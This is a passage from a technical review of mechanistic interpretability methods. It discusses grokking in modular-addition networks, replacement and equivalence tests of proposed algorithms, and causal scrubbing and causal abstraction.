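Cross-entropy never reaches zero. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network with perfect accuracy can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits. When the loss is near zero, large percentage changes in it correspond to tiny changes in probability. At a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, the right answer typically has a probability of 99.99998%.

The side route mentioned above is a skip connection that carries the attention heads' output around the MLP layer and straight to the logits. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times the original, and setting it to its average tripled the loss. Nanda and colleagues call the increase significant but leave the connection out of their explanation because the starting loss is so small and accuracy did not change. That is reasonable, but by the same standard the 77% improvement from the stricter neuron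 replacement is no more impressive, since it is a change of similar size in the other direction.

A common remedy is to rescale the loss so that the original network scores 100% and guessing scores 0%. The last column of the table shows the results of Nanda and colleagues rescaled this way.

| Change to the network | Fitted constants | Loss | Multiple of original loss | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
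| None | – | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 100% |
| 433 neurons replaced with polynomials | 3,897 | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.03 | 100% |
| Neurons reduced to waves in a + b | 2 per neuron and frequency | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.23 | 100% |
| Sigmoid replaced with a line | 4 | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.88 | 100% |
| Neuron values: ten directions kept | 5,120 | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.49 | 100% |
| Neuron values: ten directions removed | 5,120 | 5.27 | 22 million | −11% |
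| Logits reduced to key frequencies | 4,520 | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 | 100% |
| Logits replaced with five cosines | 5 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.20 | 100% |
| Skip connection around MLP set to zero | 0 | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 | 100% |
| Skip connection around attention set to zero | 0 | 19.1 | 79 million | −304% |
| Attention heads set to zero | 0 | 24.3 | 100 million | −414% |

The rescaled score clearly separates the components the network needs from the rest. Removing the skip connection around the MLP lowers the score by only 0.00001 percentage points, which supports the decision to ignore it. But the score is too coarse to rank the successful replacements. Even Balcells's removal of every frequency-52 neuron, which multiplied the loss by 120,000, would score 99.5%.

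Leads are easier to interpret than either column. Multiplying a small loss by 3.8 is roughly the same as subtracting 1.3 from every lead, and dividing it by 5 is roughly the same as adding 1.6. The typical lead in this network is 15 or more, so by this measure, removing the skip connection and replacing the logits with five cosines both change the network modestly, and by similar amounts.

Another result from Balcells is a reason not to read much into very low losses. Keeping only the waves in a + b in the logits, with a separate set of coefficients for each of the 113 answers, reduced the loss to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, about 45 times lower than with the five-cosine formula. But this takes 1,130 fitted constants instead of five, so the lower loss isn't better evidence for the explanation.

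### Restricted and excluded loss

The same kind of filter can be applied to checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. Nanda and colleagues used it to define two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms at the five key frequencies. It measures how well a checkpoint would do if it used only the rotation algorithm.

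Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing these five should hardly affect them. If excluded loss is high, the checkpoint relies on the algorithm even for examples it was trained on.

Plotted over training, the two measures divide it into three phases:

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
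|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

A circuit here is the set of weights that together carry out the algorithm. In the middle phase, the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen questions doesn't reflect this. Its total weight falls at the same time, which suggests that weight decay drives the switch. The memorized part still disturbs the logits on unseen questions, which hides the progress. Restricted loss reveals the progress early by removing the memorized part by hand. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes that part from the network itself, and test accuracy jumps suddenly even though the network switched to the algorithm gradually.

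In a run without weight decay, which never grokked, excluded loss never rose either, so there was no sign of a hidden circuit.

Both measures rely on hindsight because they use key frequencies taken from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention that excluded loss can avoid this if it is computed separately for each of the 56 frequencies and the highest value is taken, which gives broadly similar curves. They still could not predict when a network would grok, because they knew of no threshold that either measure has to cross.

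### Other seeds, moduli and tasks

Nanda and colleagues applied the same logit filters to networks trained from four more random seeds. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. All five runs went through the same three phases. Memorization ended around epoch 1,400 in each run, but the timing of the later phases varied.

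Results varied across other moduli. Networks for modulus 109 behaved like those for 113. Networks for 53 grokked only after Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. Networks for 401 generalized immediately at every weight decay tried, so they did not grok. For 53 and 109, the sum of cosines explained 88% to 98% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues obtained these figures by measuring how well the formula fits, without replacing any neurons.

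The fit was much poorer in one network for modulus 113 that had trained on 80% of all pairs. It had only two key frequencies, and the cosines explained 64% of the variance in its logits, although it answered over 99.95% of unseen questions correctly. Nanda and colleagues still count it as a variant of the same algorithm. Testing accuracy after replacing the logits with the formula would not reveal the unexplained variance.

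Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the method to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of five objects. In their explanation, the network represents each of the 120 reorderings as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. With rotation matrices, this becomes the algorithm for modular addition. Replacing neurons with the predicted matrix entries cut the loss by 70%, from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.00 × 10⁻⁷. The three phases appeared again, with some overlap.

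Chughtai and colleagues' results for addition modulo 113 are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Over four transformers, restricted loss averaged 0.021, while the ordinary test loss averaged 2.67 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the algorithm's waves multiplied the loss by about 80,000, whereas in the original experiments it lowered the loss. They describe this kind of restriction as leaving performance unaffected, which is nearly true on the rescaled measure, where a loss of 0.021 still scores 99.6%. The high average may also come from a single bad run, such as one in which the analysis missed a frequency that the network was using.

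Restricted loss does not always fall long before a network generalizes, either. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted it to networks that determine whether two numbers are both even or both odd. In runs they selected for a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training examples and generalizing, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. Training had changed well before that. From about the middle of the plateau in one typical run, briefly increasing weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner, and briefly decreasing it made the network generalize later.

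## Replacing all the weights, before and after grokking

Nanda and colleagues replaced one component at a time and left the rest of the trained network in place. Swaroop replaced every weight of a network at once and kept only four numbers per neuron. The replacement gave almost exactly the same answers as the original network when the original had grokked. But when the original had only memorized its training examples, the replacement did not behave like it. The replacement answered most unseen questions correctly, while the original got virtually all of them wrong.

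The originals were ReLU networks for addition modulo 97, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. Swaroop trained them on 30% of the 9,409 input pairs and tested them on the rest. Some had clean training data, and for others Swaroop added label noise by changing between 5% and 30% of the training answers to random wrong ones. Swaroop used 15 random seeds for each noise level, and saved each network at the end of training and also at the saturation checkpoint, when it first fitted 99% of its training examples.

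### Square waves in the trained weights

Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: one for the values of a, one for the values of b and one for the possible answers. In clean networks that had grokked, the lists for a and b were close to square waves. On average, 68% of a neuron's weights for a were within 10% of its typical high or low value. In networks with GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, only 38% were.

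The Fourier transform gives a second check. A perfect square wave at frequency k is a sum of cosines at k, 3k, 5k and so on, and the cosines at 3k and 5k are 1/3 and 1/5 as high as the one at k. In the widest networks Swaroop trained, these ratios were 0.22 and 0.07. Other multiples of k had ratios of 0.04 to 0.06, so the wave at 3k stood out and the one at 5k barely did. The weights are rough square waves, with sloping edges and some noise. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this shape begin to form when they trained ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency. Small waves at 3k and 5k appeared in the input weights during training.

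Swaroop also scored how periodic each neuron was by dividing the size of its strongest wave by the average size of all its waves. Random weights score 2 to 3. In the clean grokked networks, about 233 of the 256 neurons scored above 7.5, and silencing the others changed accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. In every high-scoring neuron, the three lists shared one frequency, and the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's formula.

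### The recipe

To rebuild a network, Swaroop did the following for each neuron:

1. Find the strongest wave in the weights for a and note its frequency.
2. Note the phases of the waves in all three lists: α for a, β for b and γ for the answers.
3. Discard everything else, including the heights of the waves, all weaker waves and the biases.
4. Write new weights at the noted frequency and phases, with square waves of height 1 for the inputs and a cosine wave of height 1 for the answers.

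The recipe replaces 3 × 97 × 256 = 74,496 weights with 4 × 256 = 1,024 fitted constants, or 1.4% as many, and the rebuilt network gets no further training. Unlike the hand-built constructions, the recipe doesn't force γ to equal α + β, so if a trained network had not learned this relation, its rebuilt version would fail.

The table shows accuracy on unseen questions, averaged over the 15 seeds. The last column is for a second version of the recipe that keeps the learned heights and biases.

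| Label noise | Final: original | Final: rebuilt | Saturation: original | Saturation: rebuilt | Saturation: rebuilt with learned heights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 0.00% | 84.9% | 56.1% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 61.0% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.02% | 82.9% | 63.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 57.0% |
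| 25% | 1.2% | 97.4% | 0.04% | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 46.5% |

The saturation checkpoints do worse than guessing, which would get about 1% right. This is likely because every clean training example that shares a number with an unseen question has a different answer. If 3 + 4 is unseen, then 3 + 5, 3 + 6 and all the other sums with a 3 are evidence against 7, so a network that generalizes only from such overlaps will avoid the right answer.

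As a control, Swaroop applied the recipe to random weights. The resulting network got about 1 in 97 questions right, so the recipe alone doesn't produce a working adder.

### How much the recipe contributes

The rebuilt networks depend on little from the trained ones. Swaroop's hand-built network of the same size worked almost as well with random frequencies and input phases. So 768 of the 1,024 fitted constants could be close to arbitrary, if the frequencies and phases are well spread. Performance depends mainly on the other 256, the output phases, and specifically on how close each γ is to α + β.

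The phases don't have to match very closely. When a phase is off, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer shrinks by the cosine of the error, while the noise stays about the same. The rebuilt clean saturation checkpoint scores 85.2%, the same as a hand-built network with exact phases and roughly 145 neurons. For a network with 256 neurons to get that score, the average cosine has to be about √(145/256) ≈ 0.75, which means a typical error of around 40°. This rough estimate is in line with the correlation of 0.68 between γ and α + β that Swaroop measured at this checkpoint. An adder with such inaccurate phases still works because the errors of 256 neurons largely cancel.

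At saturation, individual neurons hardly look periodic. None scored above 7.5, and the average of 2.57 is within the range for random weights. If the rest of a neuron's spectrum resembles that of random numbers, its strongest wave accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its input weights, and the recipe discards the rest. The three lists had the same strongest frequency in 16% of neurons, far more than the 0.04% expected by chance, but the recipe imposes a shared frequency on the other 84%. It presumably takes all three phases at the frequency it found for a, because phases from waves of different frequencies would not be expected to add up.

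The equal heights help too. With learned heights and biases, the score for the clean saturation checkpoint drops from 85.2% to 55.2%, while the scores for final checkpoints change by less than a percentage point. Swaroop infers that the heights and biases are not yet suitable for the task at saturation. But this version doesn't restore the waves to their true strength either, because it estimates each height from a neuron's largest positive and negative weights. When most of the variation in those weights is not part of the wave, the estimate mainly reflects that other variation.

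The experiment gives little information about the shape of the waves. In clean grokked networks, cosine input waves did as well as square ones (99.96% against 99.92%). Networks with GELU or SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU, also scored over 99% when rebuilt with square waves, even though their own weights do not form square waves. The evidence for square waves in ReLU networks comes from the weights themselves.

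### Why the recipe fails with tanh

With tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the trained networks answered 99.6% of unseen questions correctly, while the rebuilt ones answered 0.8% correctly. In the trained networks, γ was close to α + β in some neurons and α + β + 180° in others.

The missing biases are the likely cause. Tanh is an odd function, so reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. If both input phases shift by half a turn, the neuron's input and value both change sign. But α + β increases by a full turn, so the output wave stays the same. For every pair of phases that raises the right answer's logit, another pair therefore lowers it by the same amount, and the average contribution is zero.

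A bias breaks this symmetry. For a bias m and a small input x, tanh(m + x) contains the term −t(1 − t²)x², where t = tanh(m), and squaring supplies the multiplication needed for addition on a circle. The coefficient has the opposite sign to the bias. A negative coefficient needs an output wave turned by 180°, which would explain the two phase relations. He and colleagues report a related result for addition modulo 23. They trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², but with the odd functions x and x³ it dropped to 4.1% and 3.6%, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

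If this explanation is right, the tanh networks also add with waves, and the failure comes from step 3 of the recipe. Rebuilding these networks with their biases would test the explanation. Other networks may have no such waves to extract. Ootani's tiny transformer learned addition modulo 10 without arranging the digits on a circle.

### Preserving behavior and recovering an algorithm

Swaroop measured accuracy, but the results also put bounds on how often the original and rebuilt networks agree. For the clean grokked networks, both versions are right on at least 99.9% of unseen questions, so the replacement preserves these networks' behavior.

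For the clean saturation checkpoint, the original network answers none of the unseen questions correctly and the rebuilt version answers 85.2% correctly, so they can give the same answer on at most 14.8%. For the final networks with 30% noise, the limit is 4.6%. Both rebuilt versions fail the replacement test badly, but they show that someone who knows what to look for can recover a working method of addition from the weights.

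Recovering an algorithm from a network is weak evidence that the network uses it, because a correct method of addition gets the answers right however the network works, as with the five-cosine formula. Swaroop's recipe uses only the weights and fits nothing to the answers, so its success is evidence about the weights, but not about what produces the network's answers.

Swaroop concludes that grokking does not discover the algorithm but "sharpens one that was already there". There is good evidence that a rough version of the phase relation exists at saturation, because the recipe gets 85% from those weights and 1% from random ones. But this does not show that the network was already adding this way. It was then answering every unseen question wrong, so anything the waves contributed was too weak to determine its answers.

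Nanda and colleagues found that restricted loss was still high when their transformer finished memorizing. The apparent conflict with Swaroop's result may come from the methods as well as the different networks. Restricted loss leaves the waves in a + b at their strength in the network, whereas Swaroop's recipe sets them all to the same strength. Both results would follow if the phases line up first and the waves grow later.

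### Testing whether a network uses its waves

To test whether a network uses its waves, a researcher has to change or remove them and see whether its answers change. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, came close to such a test. They trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Even at 80%, the right answer to a question is 28 times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one, so there is still a rule to find. For each neuron, they kept only the strongest wave in the output weights and the waves of the same frequency in the input weights, all at their learned heights. The filtered networks answered nearly all unseen questions correctly, even at 80% noise.

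They also built the complement, a network made of everything the filter had removed. It still gave most of the false training answers but did poorly on unseen questions, which indicates that the false answers come mainly from the parts of the weights outside the waves. Swaroop's experiment lacks this control. The separation is not exact. ReLU acts on the sum of a neuron's inputs, so the outputs of the two partial networks don't add up to the original's output. Liu and Lu also trained networks on subtraction and found that γ was close to α − β. This is reassuring, because a filter that imposed the rule for addition would have produced α + β again.

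In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) removed whole neurons instead. They trained a network with squared activations on half of all pairs, with 35% of the answers wrong. It learned the false answers and also did well on unseen questions. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network gave fewer of the false answers it had learned, while its accuracy on unseen questions stayed high. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, the reverse happened. This is direct evidence that the network used its periodic neurons to answer unseen questions.

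The same approach would not work at Swaroop's saturation checkpoints, where no neuron is clearly periodic. Even in Liu and Lu's fully trained networks, removing neurons improved accuracy on unseen questions much less than filtering the waves did. They conclude that the rule and the memorized answers share neurons, so a test has to act on the waves inside each neuron.

One way to do this would be to turn every neuron's strongest output wave by one step on its circle, which is 2πk/97 for a neuron with frequency k, and leave all the other weights unchanged. In a rebuilt network, this raises every answer by 1. If the original network's answers also rise by 1, it uses the waves, and if they don't change, the waves are present but have too weak an influence to change the answers.

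Two further controls would test the idea of sharpening. The first is to try the recipe on networks that have memorized completely random answers. These would be a better comparison than random weights, because training has shaped them but they had no rule to learn. The second is to check whether each neuron has the same frequency and phases at saturation as after grokking. Most neurons should keep theirs if grokking sharpens existing waves, while many neurons switching would mean that grokking builds at least part of the algorithm anew.

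### How the phases line up during training

He and colleagues explain how phases could line up before the waves grow. In their network, a and b share the same input weights, so the output phase should be twice the input phase. Let D be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase, u the height of the input wave and v the height of the output wave. With squared activations and very small initial weights, the heights grow at the rates

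du/dt ≈ 2p·u·v·cos D and dv/dt ≈ p·u²·cos D.

The waves grow fastest when the phases match (D = 0), and they shrink when D is more than 90°. Meanwhile, the two phases turn towards each other at speeds proportional to sin D. If u and v start out equal, the growth of the output wave and the remaining error are linked by

sin D = sin D₀ / (R(2R² − 1)),

where D₀ is the initial error and R is the height of the output wave relative to its starting value. Take a neuron that starts with an error of 90°. By the time its output wave is 1.8 times its original height, R(2R² − 1) is about 10 and the error is down to 6°. The phases are nearly right while the wave is still tiny.

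Swaroop's recipe would detect this stage easily, because it uses the phases and ignores the heights. But the derivation assumes that the network trains on every possible pair, so it has nothing to memorize. It also assumes that each neuron starts with a single frequency. He and colleagues relax the second assumption in a further result, in which each neuron starts with many frequencies and one comes to dominate. If they all start at the same height, the one with the smallest initial phase error becomes dominant. A neuron's random starting weights therefore largely determine its eventual frequency, even though Swaroop's recipe recovers no working adder from random weights.

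Their grokking experiment, which used ReLU and trained on three quarters of the pairs, is consistent with this explanation. By the end of memorization, the phases were roughly aligned and one frequency was starting to dominate each neuron, though many weaker waves were still present. Weight decay then removed most of the weaker waves while the dominant one kept growing, so "sharpening" is a fair description of this stage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why training favors waves in the first place, and attributes this to statistics of the training data.

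Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured how long a network can have useful neuron values without using them well in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31. Their unusual update rule moves the weights a fixed distance at every step, apart from weight decay, even when the loss is flat. From update 4,500 to 12,000, a window chosen in advance, every network got all its training examples right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen examples rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

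During training, the researchers repeatedly fitted a fresh set of output weights to the neurons' current values, using only the training pairs. They never put these weights into the networks. The fresh weights reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions at update 6,500, while the networks' own output weights did so between updates 9,631 and 11,665. For over 3,000 updates, the neurons' values supported a rule that the networks were not yet applying reliably.

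These results only partly support the idea that the algorithm is already there when a network finishes memorizing, because much of the useful structure formed later. The networks first fitted their training examples long before the window began, but the fresh output weights did not reach 90% until update 6,500. Over the window, the share of the variation in the neurons' values that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%.

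Fresh output weights can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove this for a specially constructed network. Its neurons can express any function of a and b from the start, so the fitting procedure only has to find a better way to combine them. Fresh output weights become accurate after a single update, but the network itself does not become accurate until the end of the window.

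The order also reversed in their transformers. They fitted fresh output weights there too, and these reached 50% accuracy after the network itself did in all 30 runs, typically 500 to 1,200 updates later. A method of reading out the rule can therefore reach a given accuracy before or after the network does, so a low score early in training would not prove that the rule is absent.

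## Replacing layers with program steps, one at a time and in sequence

The rotation algorithm amounts to a short program, and Nanda and colleagues tested pieces of it separately. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also ran the hand-built steps in sequence, so that a mistake in an early step could carry into later ones. They also checked whether the values inside the program match those inside the network. They borrowed from abstract interpretation, a technique for analyzing complicated software using a simpler approximation of what it does.

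### Two maps and four tests

A layer turns one list of numbers into another, while a program step works with symbols, such as "cos(wa) = 0.31" or "the first clause is true". To replace a layer with a program step, a researcher therefore needs a map α from activations to symbols and a map γ from symbols back to activations.

In an example with a three-layer network and a three-step program, h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the activations after each layer, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the program's values after each step. Palumbo and colleagues define four tests for each layer i. The middle column shows the route of each test for layer 2, and "rest" means all layers after layer i.

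| Test | Route for layer 2 | Condition for layer i |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | input → step 1 → step 2, compared with the activations after layer 2 | sᵢ = αᵢ(hᵢ) |
| Component equivalence | input → layer 1 → α → step 2, compared with the activations after layer 2 | stepᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁)) = αᵢ(hᵢ) |
| Prefix replaceability | input → step 1 → step 2 → γ → layer 3 → answer | rest(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = original answer |
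| Component replaceability | input → layer 1 → α → step 2 → γ → layer 3 → answer | rest(γᵢ(stepᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁)))) = original answer |

Here, a component is a single layer, and a prefix is everything from the input through layer i. The equivalence tests compare internal values without changing the network, while the replaceability tests replace parts of it. The error ε of a test is the share of inputs on which the two things being compared differ, so for a replaceability test it is 100% minus the agreement rate.

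Palumbo and colleagues also describe two stricter requirements, which they leave for future work. A compiler should be able to turn the program into a network with the same architecture as the original, or even the same weights.

### Steps that pass alone and fail together

A made-up example shows why testing each component separately is not enough. Suppose a network has three layers that each add 1 to a number, and it then rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Someone mistakenly explains each layer as adding 1.2. The maps α and γ leave the numbers unchanged, and the input is 4.

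| Layers replaced | Values | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 | 7 |
| 1 only | 4 → 5.2 → 6.2 → 7.2 | 7 |
| 2 only | 4 → 5 → 6.2 → 7.2 | 7 |
| 3 only | 4 → 5 → 6 → 7.2 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 → 5.2 → 6.4 → 7.4 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 → 5.2 → 6.4 → 7.6 | 8 |

The same happens for every whole number. The component replaceability error is 0% at each layer, but the complete program gets every answer wrong.

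Palumbo and colleagues prove that, for the equivalence tests, the chain's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the chain is wrong on at most 40%, or on about 33% if the errors are independent. For the replaceability tests, they could derive such a limit only under strong extra assumptions, such as that every layer is invertible. The prefix tests are therefore worth running even when every component has passed.

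### Three steps of modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to the transformer for addition modulo 113, with this program:

1. Calculate cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at the five key frequencies. This step corresponds to the embedding.
2. Combine them into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with the addition formulas. This corresponds to the attention heads and the MLP neurons.
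3. Calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) for every answer c, add up the five frequencies and pick the highest total. This corresponds to the output weights.

The program has only five fitted constants, the key frequencies, but the maps have far more. The maps are linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and Palumbo and colleagues fitted the weights on the network's training pairs. A linear map from the ten waves in a + b to the 512 neurons has 5,120 weights.

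The program matched the network on every test input, which Palumbo and colleagues report as an error of 0.000335. They always give the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method. When there are no mismatches, the calculation is short. If the true error rate is ε, then n randomly chosen inputs all match with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The upper bound is the ε at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

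(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An ε of 0.000335 corresponds to an n of about 8,940, which fits the 8,939 pairs that remain after setting aside 30% of the 12,769 for training. If the program disagreed with the network on 1 input in 3,000, a sample of this size would have a 5% chance of containing no disagreement.

Such an interval is useful when researchers can test only a sample of the possible inputs. It is hardly needed here, because counting the mismatches among all 12,769 pairs would give the exact error rate.

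The replacements after steps 1 and 2 are better evidence than the replacement of all three layers. In those two tests, the remaining trained layers received activations built only from waves at the key frequencies, and they still gave the original answers. Once the program has replaced all three layers, any correct method of addition would pass, as with the five-cosine formula.

### When two values count as equal

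The equivalence tests need a rule for when two values count as the same. Exact equality doesn't work for decimals, because the last digits almost never agree. Without rounding, the first step had an error of 1, meaning it failed on every input, so Palumbo and colleagues rounded its values to three decimal places.

Rounding did not help with the second step, where the error was still 1 even with values compared to a single decimal place. The perfect match comes from a different rule, which counts two sets of values as equal if swapping them changes neither the program's answer nor the network's.

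This rule makes the second step's equivalence tests much weaker. They are supposed to check the inside of the network, but under this rule they check only the answers that internal values lead to, which the replaceability tests already cover. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores variation that makes no difference to the answer but limits what the equivalence tests can show about internal behavior.

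The network's values could be close to the predicted waves on every question and still give an error of 1, because the rounding rule is strict. The second step outputs ten values, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and all ten must match the network's values when rounded to one decimal place. Nanda and colleagues found that these waves explain at most 98% of the variance along the directions the output weights use. If 2% of a cosine's variance is unexplained, the typical error is about 0.1. A value with an error of that size rounds to the right decimal about 37% of the time. If the ten errors are independent, all ten values round correctly about 0.005% of the time, or for less than one pair in 8,939.

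The two rules give errors of 0 and 1 for the same step, and neither describes it well. The network computes approximate waves that are good enough for the answers. Reporting how far the values typically differ, or plotting the error against a range of tolerances, would be more informative.

### A network that checks logical formulas

The second network that Palumbo and colleagues tested solves a problem called 2-SAT. Its input is a formula like "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The network has to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. The network is a transformer with two blocks, each made up of attention heads and an MLP layer, and it classifies 99.76% of unseen formulas correctly.

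The proposed program also has three steps. It splits the formula into clauses, checks 34 conditions about which of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the formula, and answers "satisfiable" if at least one condition holds. Each condition describes when one of 34 neurons in the second block is active. The other neurons barely affect the answer.

The first block is supposed to split the formula into clauses. Palumbo and colleagues calculated a typical activation vector for every possible clause. Their α finds the typical vector closest to the network's activations, and their γ writes that vector back and sets activations elsewhere in the formula to their averages. α recovered the right clauses in every test formula, but replacing the block still changed up to 4.2% of the answers. Either the second block must be using something in the trained activations besides the clauses, or the averages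 must be disturbing it.

Here too, the result depends on what counts as equal. If "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as different clauses, the first step's equivalence error rises from nearly zero to 84.9%. But ignoring the order is easy to justify because the two clauses mean the same thing. This reason doesn't depend on the network's answers, unlike the rule for the second step of modular addition.

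Palumbo and colleagues compared two explanations of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. The other uses small decision trees, in which some assignments can also switch a neuron off.

| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 34 neurons described wrongly | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answers changed by the replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |
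| Answers changed without amplification | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists preserve the answers better than the decision trees do, even though the trees describe the neurons more accurately, so a researcher who looked only at answers would choose the less accurate description.

The last row shows the effect of changing the value that γ gives active neurons. The map α counts a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but γ sets every active neuron to 2. When γ used 0.5 instead, the replacement with decision trees changed almost a quarter of the answers. This is a poor result, because even a network that always gave the same answer would differ from the original on only about half of the formulas.

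The output weights explain why amplification helps. Each neuron adds at least 2.9 times its value to the score for "satisfiable", while the attention heads lower this score by up to 6. One neuron with a value of 2 is roughly enough to overcome that, but one with a value of 0.5 is not. The trained network sometimes needs several moderately active neurons to overcome it together, so the program's rule that a single condition is enough describes the amplified network better than the trained one. Amplification is a fix applied inside γ, and the 2 is another constant chosen to make the replacement work.

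This network also shows how errors spread through a program. Palumbo and colleagues damaged the first step by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time. Each formula has ten clauses, so this affected nearly 10% of formulas. The error of the complete program rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, but the results of the component tests for the second and third steps did not change, because those tests take their inputs from the trained layers. Later steps can also cancel earlier errors. The decision trees get at least one neuron wrong on up to 18.2% of formulas, but the program's final answer differs from the network's on only 1.3%, because one correct active neuron is enough.

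Redundancy can also hide a bad replacement, because another part of the network that carries the same information may make up for it. Palumbo and colleagues suggest replacing every possible combination of parts, but in practice there are too many to test.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing also compare a network with a proposed algorithm. But they insert activations that the network produced on other inputs, so the researcher does not have to build any.

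Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Its usual test is the interchange intervention. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a 1, and then adds the tens digits. For 27 + 64 it carries a 1, and for 18 + 11 it does not. If the algorithm runs on 27 + 64 but uses the carry from 18 + 11, it outputs 81 instead of 91.

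The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, overwriting the activations that supposedly hold the carry in 27 + 64 with those from 18 + 11. If the network also answers 81, it matches the algorithm on this pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after a swap. The procedure is activation patching with a definite prediction of the new answer.

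Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which rearranges the activations so that the variable occupies a few coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the map. Distributed alignment search trains the map until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The map is usually limited to rotations.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns an explanation into a list of activation swaps that should not affect the network's performance if the explanation is correct. If the neurons in the modular-addition network affect the output only through the information they carry about a + b, their values for 3 + 4 should be interchangeable with their values for 110 + 10, because both sums equal 7 modulo 113. Any part that is unimportant under the explanation can receive activations from a random input. The method makes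 many such swaps at once, working backwards from the output, and measures how much performance drops.

This test would not reveal whether the neurons compute waves, because a lookup table that stored the same values for every pair with the same sum would also pass. Redwood Research notes that a causal scrubbing hypothesis matches parts of the algorithm to parts of the network but doesn't specify how to translate a value into an activation. A replacement test has to supply that translation, so it tests a more specific claim. Swapped activations, however, come from the network itself, while a hand-built activation, such as the amplified 2, may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

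Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation by accident. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) constructs cases in which the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. An agreement rate avoids this problem, because a changed answer on one input cannot cancel a changed answer on another. Splitting an explanation into smaller steps also makes scrubbing a stricter test. A reply to that paper points out that scrubbing can distinguish two sorting methods with identical outputs if the hypothesis includes their intermediate steps.

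Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both patching and causal scrubbing as forms of causal abstraction. Palumbo and colleagues instead emphasize the differences, holding that causal abstraction has a counterpart to α but not γ, and causal scrubbing has one to γ but not α. Both methods judge an explanation mainly by the network's outputs, without directly comparing internal values. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under every intervention does not by itself establish where in the network a variable is represented.

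### How much work the maps do

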